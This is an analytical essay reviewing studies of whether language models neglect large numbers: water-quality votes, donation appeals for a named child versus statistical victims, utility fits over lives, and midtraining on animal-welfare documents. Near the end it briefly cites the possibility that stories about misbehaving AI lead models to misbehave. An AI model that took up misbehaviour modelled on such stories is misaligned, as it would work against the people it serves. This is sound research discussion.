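An adviser who recommends paying less for a program that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a donor who gives the same amount to help one child as to help eight may never have compared the two. Alexander and Kling (2026) used this difference to build a stricter test in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They took a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins and asked six language models to advise a four-person household on how to vote.

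Each question proposed an improvement in water quality, paid for by an annual household tax for five years. The improvements varied in two ways:

- **Quality.** Level 1 was the natural state and Level 6 was extreme degradation. One policy raised every area by one level, another brought every area up to at least Level 3, and the most ambitious brought every area up to at least Level 2.
- **Area.** The policy covered the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which was about 25 times larger than the home watershed and contained it.

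Alexander and Kling repeated each question at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and at three household incomes. They asked ten times at each combination, for 16,200 votes in total. They defined the household's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the model's votes were yes. If a model still voted yes at least half the time at $3,000, the household's willingness to pay was above $3,000.

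Two of the models barely responded to the price. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Because these two models approved almost everything, we can learn little from the test about their sensitivity to scope.

The other four models responded to price, though two did so mainly for the distant watershed. Every scored comparison followed the expected pattern when a distant watershed replaced the household's own. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the home watershed within it in five of eight scored comparisons. By a second estimate, Sonnet 4.5 would have a household with an income of $35,000 pay up to $1,620 a year to bring its own watershed to Level 3, but only $919 to do the same for the whole region. The two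 newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test the researchers could score.

To pass, the value only had to stay the same or rise. The table gives the second set of estimates, for a household with an income of $75,000, beside the average values from the original survey of people. Each cell shows the value of improving the home watershed, then the value of improving the whole region.

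| Who answered | One level better | At least Level 3 | At least Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 → $1,463 | $1,220 → $1,058 | $1,808 → $1,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 → $2,066 | $1,184 → $1,747 | Both above $3,000 |
| People (average) | $316 → $300 | $217 → $207 | $492 → $463 |

Sonnet 5's value for the one-level improvement was 27% higher when the area was about 25 times larger, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.07, slightly above the 0.02 from the bird survey. Its values for the other two improvements fell slightly, but not statistically significantly. Terra's values rose by 27% for one improvement and 48% for another. The survey respondents' average values did not rise for any of the three, so the new models were at least somewhat more sensitive to area than people were.

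Sonnet 5's value for the distant watershed, $462 for a one-level improvement, gives another way to judge the size of its response. Expanding from the home watershed to the whole region adds about 24 times the home watershed's area but raised the value by only $308. Diminishing value alone does not easily explain why so much extra area added no more value than the single distant watershed. The comparison is not a strict adding-up test, because nobody asked the model to value the rest of the region on the assumption that the home watershed was already clean. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that $308 is less than $462.

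The water survey shows that newer models can rank two options correctly, but it does not show how they would weigh a thousand lives against a million, because distance matters differently for water and for lives. A household may have good reasons to care mainly about nearby water, which it drinks, fishes in and swims in, so an adviser who places little value on a river hundreds of miles away could be serving the household well. A model that advises a government or charity on saving lives lacks that justification, because distance from the adviser does not make a life less valuable to the person who might lose it.

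The test has other limits. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. They ran many of the region and watershed questions a week apart, and the developers could have changed the two newest models in between. But the same-day comparisons, for households with an income of $35,000, gave the same result.

### Inferring values from forced choices

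A payment confuses the value of a good with the limits of a budget. Choices between outcomes avoid this problem because the model does not have to pay. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such choices to infer how much models value many different outcomes, including lives saved in different countries. Their method has four steps:

1. They write outcomes that combine a quantity with a group, such as a certain number of lives saved in Japan.
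2. They show the model two outcomes and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
3. They repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the options. Some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference, and averaging over both orders turns this habit into an even split.
4. They search for the utilities that best predict how often the model chooses each outcome.

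The fourth step uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5. The number in brackets is 1/0.71, or about 1.4, so the model should choose x about 92% of the time. If the means were equal, it would choose each outcome half the time.

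To relate utility to quantity, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a determines how quickly utility rises with that number, and b is the utility of saving one life. This is Fechner's law with a different starting point, so every tenfold increase in lives adds the same utility.

They report that the curve often fits very well. However, the example they illustrate uses GPT-4o and outcomes that varied the amount of well-being for different individuals, and they excluded poorly fitting groups from their comparisons. Their results therefore don't establish a logarithmic law for lives in every model.

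The curve also helps explain their best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose the curves for two countries rise at the same rate, a, but one starts higher by 0.7. The number of lives in the lower-valued country that equals one life in the other is then e^(0.7/a), which is about two if a is 1 and about ten if a is 0.3. The same modest preference for one country therefore produces a much larger ratio when the model responds weakly to numbers. A ratio of ten to one may reflect scope insensitivity as much as it reflects a preference for one nationality.

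But the shape of the curve may not show how much the model values each additional life. A model that always prefers to save more people will choose a billion over a million, and a million over a thousand, whether it values lives proportionally or logarithmically. Those choices reveal only how it ranks the outcomes. The Thurstonian method infers how far apart two outcomes are in value from how consistently the model chooses between them, but consistency can also depend on how easy the two numbers are to tell apart. Twenty lives may be as easy to tell from ten as 20 million are from 10 million. If so, the fitted curve would look logarithmic even if the model considered the second difference a million times as important as the first.

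Choices between gambles give better evidence of how much more a model values one outcome than another. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. If this holds for large numbers of lives and the logarithmic curve is right, such a model would rather save a million people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving a billion. Offering the same choice with deaths instead of lives saved could help show whether the model gives less weight to each additional life or is avoiding risk.

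### Do the preferences hold outside the test?

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities mostly stayed similar when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation or relabeled the options. Placing the questions inside unrelated software logs also had little effect. The model's task was the same in all of these variations.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no stated task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions of the world.

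The models ranked outcomes in much the same order whether they were writing for Reddit, writing a school essay or given no stated task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But their rankings of lives in different regions were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when no task was stated.

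The sizes of the utilities also changed. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. When they compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio typically changed by a factor of about 1.9.

A change of task could matter a great deal if the utility curve is logarithmic. If the utility of saving one life is set to zero, saving a million people has only twice the utility of saving a thousand. A change of task that doubled the utility of saving a thousand people would therefore have the same effect as saving a million. The results from Trhlik and colleagues show that a curve from one setting is a poor guide to the exact trade-offs in another. They cannot show whether the curve becomes flatter or steeper when the task changes, because the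 study did not vary the number of lives.

A stable preference might also have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred the utilities of seven models, partly from choices about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

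The models did not write better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly, as they should have if their preferences motivated them. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, excluding ties, language-model judges that could not see the prize chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The judges could recognize better work, since they found an improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations when the models were urged to try hard.

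The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no cause. But the finer differences between outcomes, which the fitted utilities are meant to capture, had no detectable effect on quality.

This is good evidence against treating the utilities as goals that drive everything a model does. It is weaker evidence about decisions over lives, because writing a better essay is a very indirect way to save someone. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. Recommending a charity is much closer to choosing between two outcomes than translating a text is. A model that gives too little weight to large numbers could therefore write equally well whatever the prize and still recommend the wrong charity.

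## Does calculation correct language models' judgments?

Calculation can correct language models' judgments, but a general instruction to think before answering does not reliably do so. In Raiyan's donation experiments, models stopped favoring a named child when prompted to think about lives saved per dollar, but favored the child more when given a less specific prompt to reason. In a separate study about money, models gave ratings almost in proportion to the amounts when they saw many together, but not when they saw one at a time.

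### Four ways of asking

Raiyan tested chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He collected 8,238 answers to appeals for either a named child or the statistical victims of a famine. Some prompts did not mention reasoning, and the others contained one of three instructions to think step by step:

- The "standard" instruction was to think about the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars.
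- The "empathetic" instruction was to think about the victims' feelings, daily life and suffering, and how the donation would change their lives.
- The "utilitarian" instruction was to think about lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and how to maximize total welfare.

| Instruction | To a named child | To statistical victims | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
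| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction told models to consider the number of people and the best use of the money, but it nearly tripled the effect size, so a general reminder that numbers matter was not enough to correct the models' judgments.

The utilitarian instruction removed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents, whereas in people, arithmetic had closed it by lowering gifts to the child. The empathetic instruction raised gifts to the statistical victims by almost as much, 39 cents, and gifts to the child by 51 cents. Thinking about suffering therefore increased total giving more than thinking about cost-effectiveness did.

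The models also had little information to calculate with, because neither appeal gave the cost of saving a life. The utilitarian instruction may have worked by cueing the models to prioritize large groups, not by getting them to calculate.

### Why did reasoning widen the gap?

Raiyan suggests that a model asked to think step by step writes one sympathetic sentence after another, each strengthening the emotional tone of the next. He did not analyze the models' written reasoning, and he acknowledges that the explanation is untested.

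If written reasoning builds up sympathy for a named child, models trained to reason at length should favor the child most, but some of his other results don't fit this prediction. In the basic experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave more to the statistical victims (d = −0.43), while DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company, favored the child (d = 0.75). GPT-5.2, another reasoning model, also favored the statistical victims overall. Kimi K2.5, also a reasoning model, favored the child more than any other model did, though this result is based on few answers. Training a model to reason does not seem to shift its gifts consistently toward either the child or the statistical victims.

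The answer format is another problem. The prompt included an instruction to think before answering, but it also required an exact format that began with the donation and ended with a brief explanation. A model that followed the format and did no hidden reasoning would have stated its donation before writing any reasoning. In that case, the instruction changed the donation only through its wording.

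A simpler explanation is that the child's appeal gave models more to reason about. It described how a gift would help provide food, schooling and medical care, while the famine statistics included nothing about what a gift would do. A model told to consider "the impact of your donation" could easily describe the impact on the child. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the same details to the statistical appeal, and test Raiyan's by reading what the models wrote.

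### Teaching models about the effect

Another experiment collected 3,798 answers. Half of the prompts included the lesson that Small and colleagues had given to people, with its example of Baby Jessica. The lesson did not change gifts to the named child, but it lowered gifts to the statistical victims by $0.18, so the gap widened from $0.36 to $0.54.

This is nearly the reverse of the human result, although Raiyan describes it as a close match. The lesson led people to give less to the child, but led models to give less to everyone else. The two results are alike only in that total giving fell.

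The lesson may have backfired because the prompt told the model to answer "as a person would". The lesson then explained that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, so a model following the prompt would use the lesson to widen the gap. Raiyan also reports that models recognized the identifiable-victim effect about 94.5% of the time, and concludes that they know about the bias but fail to correct it. However, his question named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, so answering yes required little knowledge.

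Stronger wording did not help much either. In a related experiment, one prompt called favoring identifiable victims irrational and told models to allocate resources "where they can do the most good". Models gave more overall but still favored the named child (d = 0.27). This effect was not significantly smaller than with two prompts that only described how people behave (d = 0.35 and 0.30).

### Arithmetic and side-by-side appeals

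Raiyan also had models do either five arithmetic problems or five exercises about feelings before the appeal. The models gave the named child an average of $2.84 after arithmetic and $3.35 after the exercises about feelings (d = 0.51). Gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed (d = 0.09).

As in the experiment with people, every participant did one of the two exercises. But in two of Raiyan's other experiments, models that had done neither gave the child $2.94 and $3.00. These figures suggest that thinking about feelings raised gifts more than arithmetic lowered them. In people, arithmetic probably caused most of the difference between the two exercises.

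In the side-by-side experiment, models could divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and themselves. They gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28. When they saw only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 to the named child and $2.78 to the statistical victims. Seeing both appeals together widened the gap from $0.16 to $1.19. By contrast, most people in Kogut and Ritov's experiment chose the larger group when they had to pick one side.

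Kogut and Ritov's students knew that the same sum would treat either one child or seven, but Raiyan's models were again not told how many people a few dollars would help. Raiyan's result therefore does not prove that models ignore numbers when they compare causes.

Raiyan's summary of possible remedies does not match these results. It is supposed to list the effect size before and after each remedy, but the figures in three of its five rows measure something else.

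| Remedy | Change in d, according to the summary | What the experiment found |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.35 to 0.19 | The gap in mean gifts grew from $0.36 to $0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.51 to 0.08 | 0.51 is the difference between the two exercises in gifts to the child, not a baseline effect |
| Side-by-side appeals | 0.14 to 0.07 | The gap in mean gifts grew from $0.16 to $1.19 |

The claims that arithmetic cut the effect by 84% and that comparison halved it are therefore unsupported. Raiyan lists the paper as under review, so a later version may correct them. Of the remedies he tested, only the utilitarian instruction has good evidence of removing the gap, and that evidence comes from one experiment.

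### Rating money alone and together

A study of money gives clearer evidence that comparison can help. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). For each model and setting in the main study, they simulated 30 participants, each with its own random selection of questions.

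They then fitted a power law to the ratings, with separate exponents for gains and losses. When nine instruction-tuned models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices about money. GPT-4o mini was the most extreme. Its exponent for gains was 0.03, so it rated winning £12 only about 13% higher than winning 20 pence. A base model, trained only to predict text, also had a low exponent (about 0.07), but that result comes from an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts.

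Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums one at a time with their earlier answers in view and, separately, rated all 40 gains and losses in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg repeated the study with changes of 0.2% to 12% in a stock's price.

| Setting | Exponent, sums of money | Exponent, stock prices | Increase in rating from £0.20 to £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rated alone | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 | About 2 times |
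| Earlier answers in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 | 4 to 10 times |
| All rated together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 35 to 55 times |

A proportional rating would rise 60-fold, so the two models came close to proportional when they could see every amount. Similarly, people in Hsee's experiments distinguished between exam scores much better once they knew the range.

The models may have spread their ratings across the scale without regard to feelings. Kimi K2.5's fitted curve gives £12 the maximum rating of 50 and spaces the smaller sums almost evenly below it. GPT-5-nano may sometimes have copied the amount as its rating. Marks and Vollberg flagged answers that repeated the number in the question or had other faults. The number of flagged answers was negligible except when GPT-5-nano rated all the sums together, and removing them did not change the conclusions.

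The prompt with all the sums also asked for a bare list of numbers, which might encourage even spacing. But the exponents also rose when the sums were presented one at a time with earlier answers in view, so seeing other amounts seems to raise them, at least for these two models.

### Choosing by expected value

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble. Five of the nine instruction-tuned models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. The other four were less consistent. One of them, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worth less.

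The low exponents from the separate ratings cannot explain the five models' choices. With an exponent of 0.2, a guaranteed £1 has a value of 1, while a 50% chance of £10 has a value of 0.5 × 10^0.2, or about 0.79. A model that chose by those ratings would therefore turn down the gamble, even though it pays £5 on average. In most settings, the ratings also predicted choices less accurately than formulas based on the amounts of money did.

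Adding information to the prompt did not always help. A rule of following the average payoff predicted 81% of Kimi K2.5's choices when the model made each one separately, but only 68% when the prompt included its earlier ratings and choices.

These results for money may not carry over to lives. Textbooks contain many problems about the average payoff of a gamble, so models have been trained on more calculations about money than about deaths. Diminishing sensitivity is also easier to defend for money than for lives.

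The range of numbers is also a problem, because the largest sum was only 60 times the smallest. If a model rated disasters on the same scale and gave three million deaths a 50, proportional ratings would be 1.7 for 100,000 deaths and 0.02 for 1,000. A model that rounded to whole numbers would rate 1,000 deaths as zero.

Researchers have yet to run the experiment with lives. They could ask models to rate how bad various death tolls are, separately and together, on a scale with no upper limit. They could then ask the same models to choose between a sure loss of lives and a gamble. If the separate ratings rose less than proportionally with the number of deaths, but the choices gave each death equal weight, the problem would lie mainly in how people ask the question.

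### Able to multiply, but not asked to

A model that responds too little to numbers may be unable to calculate, or it may be able to but not do so because the task does not call for it. The money study suggests the second explanation for the five models that followed average payoffs, since choosing between a gamble and a sure sum calls for multiplication and rating a single sum does not.

In Alexander and Kling's water survey, the models were free to reason before every vote, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o still often valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it. This may be because each question described only one policy, which gave the models no reason to compare the two areas.

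When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the highest tax a household should accept, letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. We can't tell whether the higher answers were better, because the question has no correct answer. If reasoning multiplied every answer by the same factor, the models would be as insensitive to scope as before.

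A model may also calculate correctly but only for the question it was asked. Suppose a charity asks which of two suppliers offers cheaper mosquito nets for a village of 500 people. A model could correctly work out the cost per net and never mention that a neighboring district, where malaria is just as common, has 500,000 people and no nets. Telling the model to calculate more carefully would not help, because the neighboring district is not part of the calculation.

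### Would an agent notice the numbers?

The hardest test is whether an agent, a model that acts for someone, will notice a large number when nobody asks about it. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiments come closest to testing this. The models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly.

This is not clear evidence that the models ignored scale. The outcomes differed in which people or animals would survive as well as how many, so a higher-ranked outcome did not necessarily save more lives. A model also has no good reason to translate a text badly when fewer lives depend on it. This second problem would remain even if the test compared ten lives with ten million from the same group.

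A better test would use a task in which the number should change the decision. For example, researchers could ask an agent to schedule repairs at 30 water-treatment plants and give it a file listing each plant's location, fault and number of customers. The instructions would not mention customers. One plant with a dangerous fault would serve 400 people in one version of the file and four million in another.

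The researchers could then check whether the agent repaired that plant earlier, or at least warned the user, when more people were at risk. They should also ask the same model directly which plant to repair first. If it answered correctly but had scheduled the plant serving four million people near the end, it could use the number but had not recognized that it mattered. None of the experiments described here can detect that failure, because they either put the number in the question or gave the model no decision that should depend on it.

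## Would an AI trained on human text inherit the numbing or its critique?

An AI trained on human text would probably inherit both the numbing and its critique, and which one shaped its answer would often depend on how the question was asked. Human text contains appeals, news stories and novels about single victims, but also work in psychology, economics and philosophy that criticizes people for neglecting numbers. No study has yet traced a model's response to large numbers of lives to particular training texts, so the evidence is indirect.

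The optimistic hypothesis is that an AI that absorbed the values in human writing would be good enough, even if nobody spelled those values out. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) argues that human writing contains much more than explicit opinions. Novels, obituaries and online discussions also convey which lives people envy and which trade-offs they consider fair.

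The same writing may also convey people's indifference to numbers. Raiyan raises the possibility that models learn the irrational side of human moral judgment along with the meaning of words.

The hypothesis is also ambiguous, because people often neglect numbers when they judge one option alone but go by them when they choose between options. A system could learn either pattern or both.

### How the text could reach behavior

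Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability the model gave it, based on the tokens before it. The total falls when the model continues a charity appeal like an appeal and an economics paper like an economics paper. The formula does not reward the model for working out which of them gives better advice.

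Suppose a model was trained on nine famine appeals for every economics paper on famine. With no other clue, it should continue in the style of an appeal 90% of the time. Now suppose the prompt contains the phrase "cost per life saved", which is 50 times as common in the papers as in the appeals. The odds shift from 9 to 1 for an appeal to 50 to 9 for a paper, so the model should continue like a paper about 85% of the time. Even a rare critique can therefore shape the answer, but only if the prompt contains wording associated with it.

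Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human raters prefer. Raters often compare two answers to the same question. One rater might approve a warm reply about a sick child and another a warm reply about a million, and neither would notice if the model had recommended a $5 donation both times. Rewarding their approval therefore does little to teach the model to respond in proportion to the numbers, although raters who value cost-effectiveness could still favor answers that reflect the critique.

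Many developers also train models to reason at length, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This should make models better at multiplying lives by probabilities, but it may not make them multiply when a question doesn't look like a calculation.

| Stage | What we would see if it favors the numbing | What we would see if it favors the critique |
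|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Base models already respond too little to numbers | Base models follow the numbers even without a cue |
| Instruction tuning | Tuned models respond even less to numbers, or favor a single victim more | Tuned models follow the numbers more closely |
| Reasoning training | Models reason fluently about one victim and ignore the rest | Models calculate even when nobody asks them to |

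The stages of training can also interact. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they are first trained on different documents about how a model should behave. The same approval from raters might therefore strengthen the numbing in one model and the critique in another.

### Does instruction tuning create the preference?

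Raiyan's basic donation experiment included base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Version | To a named child | To statistical victims | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |

Raiyan concludes that tuning amplifies the preference for the child, but the gap grew by only 13 cents. The d nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's gifts varied less. Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one. The base model's d would have been about 1.2 if its gifts had varied as little as the tuned model's. However, the tuned model always gave the child the $5 maximum, so the limit may have hidden a larger gap.

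Raiyan also cautions that the two versions may differ in more than tuning, including in their training data. Results from the smaller Llama 3 8B models cannot settle the question, because the tuned version gave $5 to everyone and the base version often failed to follow the required format.

The larger base model already favored the child (p = 0.027), so next-token prediction may be enough to produce the preference, though this is only one model. Similarly, the base model's ratings in Marks and Vollberg's study hardly rose with the sum of money. The two versions of Llama differed most clearly in generosity, with the tuned one giving $1.89 more to the child and $1.76 more to the statistical victims.

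### Recovering a trade-off that nobody had published

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a model could recover human preferences. They used 28 life stories and varied details such as each person's income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans chose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices. The survey results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them from its training text.

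GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did (a correlation of 0.33 against 0.22). The model also traded income against length of life roughly as people did. When it answered directly, it valued a longer life relative to income 44% more than people did, a difference just short of statistical significance. When it reasoned first, the difference grew to 126%.

This is good evidence for the optimistic premise that models can learn what people value and how much they value it. But it also strengthens the worry, because a model that can learn how people trade income against years of life can presumably also learn how little they respond to another million victims. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain whether models recover genuine preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences.

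The prompt limits what we can infer about the model's own behavior. It began "You are an adult American", so the model's task was to predict what people would choose, as in some of Raiyan's experiments. Researchers could test whether the model would make the same trade-offs when giving advice by removing that instruction and asking which policy a health ministry should adopt.

The study also cannot show which stage of training produced the result, because Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only tuned models. They excluded base models, which may not answer such questions consistently.

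Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting individual choices (a correlation of 0.36) but moved its trade-off further from people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that people may make such trade-offs more by intuition than by deliberation. The result shows that reasoning can change how much weight a model gives to a quantity. But the quantity here was the length of one life, between 60 and 90 years, and valuing those years more highly is not necessarily more accurate.

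### Which wording do models learn from?

Psychology papers about scope insensitivity tend to use cautious language, while charity appeals use stories and emotional words. If models learn more from one style than the other, whether they inherit the numbing or its critique depends on style as well as on the amount of each kind of text.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of wording in short passages about animals. For each feature, they used 100 pairs of passages that shared a topic but differed in that feature. In one pair, the first passage called neglecting trapped animals a form of cruelty, and the second said that leaving them in a ventilation shaft increased the risk of contamination.

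They trained one copy of a base model on the passages with the feature and another on the passages without it, then measured how strongly each preferred the pro-animal answer to 50 questions. The two answers to each question used mostly the same words about animals, so familiarity with those words could not easily explain a preference.

The score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the alternative. The table shows how much higher the score was for the copy trained on passages with each feature.

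| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Hedging weakened the pro-animal preference in both models. If the same is true of text about numbers, a critique in cautious academic prose will have less influence than its arguments deserve. Appeals have no clear advantage, though, because they combine stories and emotional words with concrete detail, which also weakened the preference. An essay that bluntly calls it wrong to ignore a million deaths might influence a model more than either.

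Llama's pro-animal score fell from 0.77 before training to 0.66 after training on the emotional passages, and to 0.49 in the copy trained on the unemotional versions. None of the passages tested whether a model responds to the number of animals.

Before this training, both base models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most people eat meat, so the models' preferences apparently did not come from common behavior. People who write about animal welfare probably care about it more than average, and people who write about scope insensitivity mostly consider it a mistake. The critique could therefore be more prominent in text than in everyday decisions. But Brazilek and Dunn note that the sentences in the pro-animal answers were also slightly more direct, so the models may have preferred those answers for their style.

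### Did training improve the scope score?

Developers can also add training text on purpose. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as further training a base model on documents meant to influence its later behavior, usually before instruction tuning. The documents look like ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried a similar method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already tuned. They trained one copy on about 2,500 invented memos, reports and news articles that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions about animals.

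The researchers created ANIMA, a benchmark of 26 questions, to test the models. Another AI model judges each answer on up to 13 criteria. The scope sensitivity criterion is whether the answer prioritizes severe harm over minor harm and harm to many animals over harm to fewer. The table shows the overall scores after further training on unrelated examples.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
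|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the model trained on documents did better on scope sensitivity than the one trained on questions and answers. They give no figure or significance test for that criterion, so we cannot tell how large the difference was or whether it was due to chance. They also give no scope score from before training. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

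The overall advantage of training on documents disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples, partly because the other model improved. But the subject of the documents still mattered. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7% after unrelated tuning, while one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. The animal model did slightly worse on three criteria, none of which was scope sensitivity.

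Even a large improvement in the scope score would not show that a model counts lives proportionally. A model can meet the criterion by putting severe harm first, regardless of how many animals suffer it. It can also rank harm to many above harm to a few while weighing numbers on a logarithmic scale.

*ANIMA*, the benchmark's page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, reports scope scores for four commercial models on an earlier version of the questions. The scores range from 0.41 to 0.64, and each is below that model's overall score. The page describes a score of 1 as a failure, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh treat it as a pass, and their reading fits the models' near-perfect scores on the control questions.

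The effect of training text may also depend on whom it describes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the possibility that stories about misbehaving AI lead models to misbehave by shaping their expectations of how AI systems act. Most writing on psychic numbing describes people, so a model could learn that people neglect numbers without learning that an AI assistant should take those numbers into account. Consistent with this, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about animal welfare had a larger effect when they linked compassion with AI assistants.

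Researchers could test this directly by training separate copies of one base model on appeals, on documents in which AI assistants count lives, and on unrelated text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varies the amount of training text from one million to one billion tokens, and researchers could do the same here. Before and after instruction tuning, they could ask each copy to value saving a thousand, a million or a billion people, with a separate prompt for each number.

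### Decisions about millions or billions of people

Inherited numbing is least likely to lead to a bad decision when a system compares programs that cost the same and whose results are certain, because even a compressed scale ranks the one that saves more people higher. The newest models passed all the scored scope tests in Alexander and Kling's water survey, so a current model would probably choose correctly if the prompt stated both numbers.

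Spending is riskier. Two models' separate ratings of money roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 0.2. If a model's budgets did the same, it would spend only about four times as much to save a billion people as to save a million. An official could avoid this by setting a value per life saved and having the model multiply it by the number of lives, but asking the model what amount seems appropriate would risk the error.

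The evidence on gambles is mixed. A model that treated lives the way most of Marks and Vollberg's models treated money would choose a 50% chance of saving a billion people over saving a million for certain, while one that followed Mazeika and colleagues' logarithmic curve would choose to save the million. An official should therefore test a model on gambles with lives before relying on it for such choices.

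Scope insensitivity is most worrying when a model judges problems one at a time. A foundation might ask a model to score each grant application from 1 to 10 as it arrives. A project that could save a thousand people might get an 8 in March, and one that could save a million might get a 9 in June. Each score would look reasonable, and nobody would see the two side by side. The foundation could instead have the model extract each project's cost and the number of lives it is expected to save, then calculate the cost per life saved. This works only if the applications contain those numbers and someone has thought to ask for them.

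A defender of the optimistic hypothesis can reply that people have the same weakness, yet they invented cost-benefit analysis to correct it. Human text contains both the bias and the procedure, and a model can apply the procedure to thousands of cases without getting tired. On this view, the model doesn't need feelings proportional to a billion deaths as long as it recognizes when to calculate, and people can instruct it to do that.

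A critic can answer that the instructions will cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Officials also differ, so a colleague may object when one overlooks a large number. If many governments rely on copies of the same model, the copies may all overlook it. The defender can reply that a shared error is easier to test for and correct than a thousand different ones, but only if someone runs the test before the governments depend on the model.
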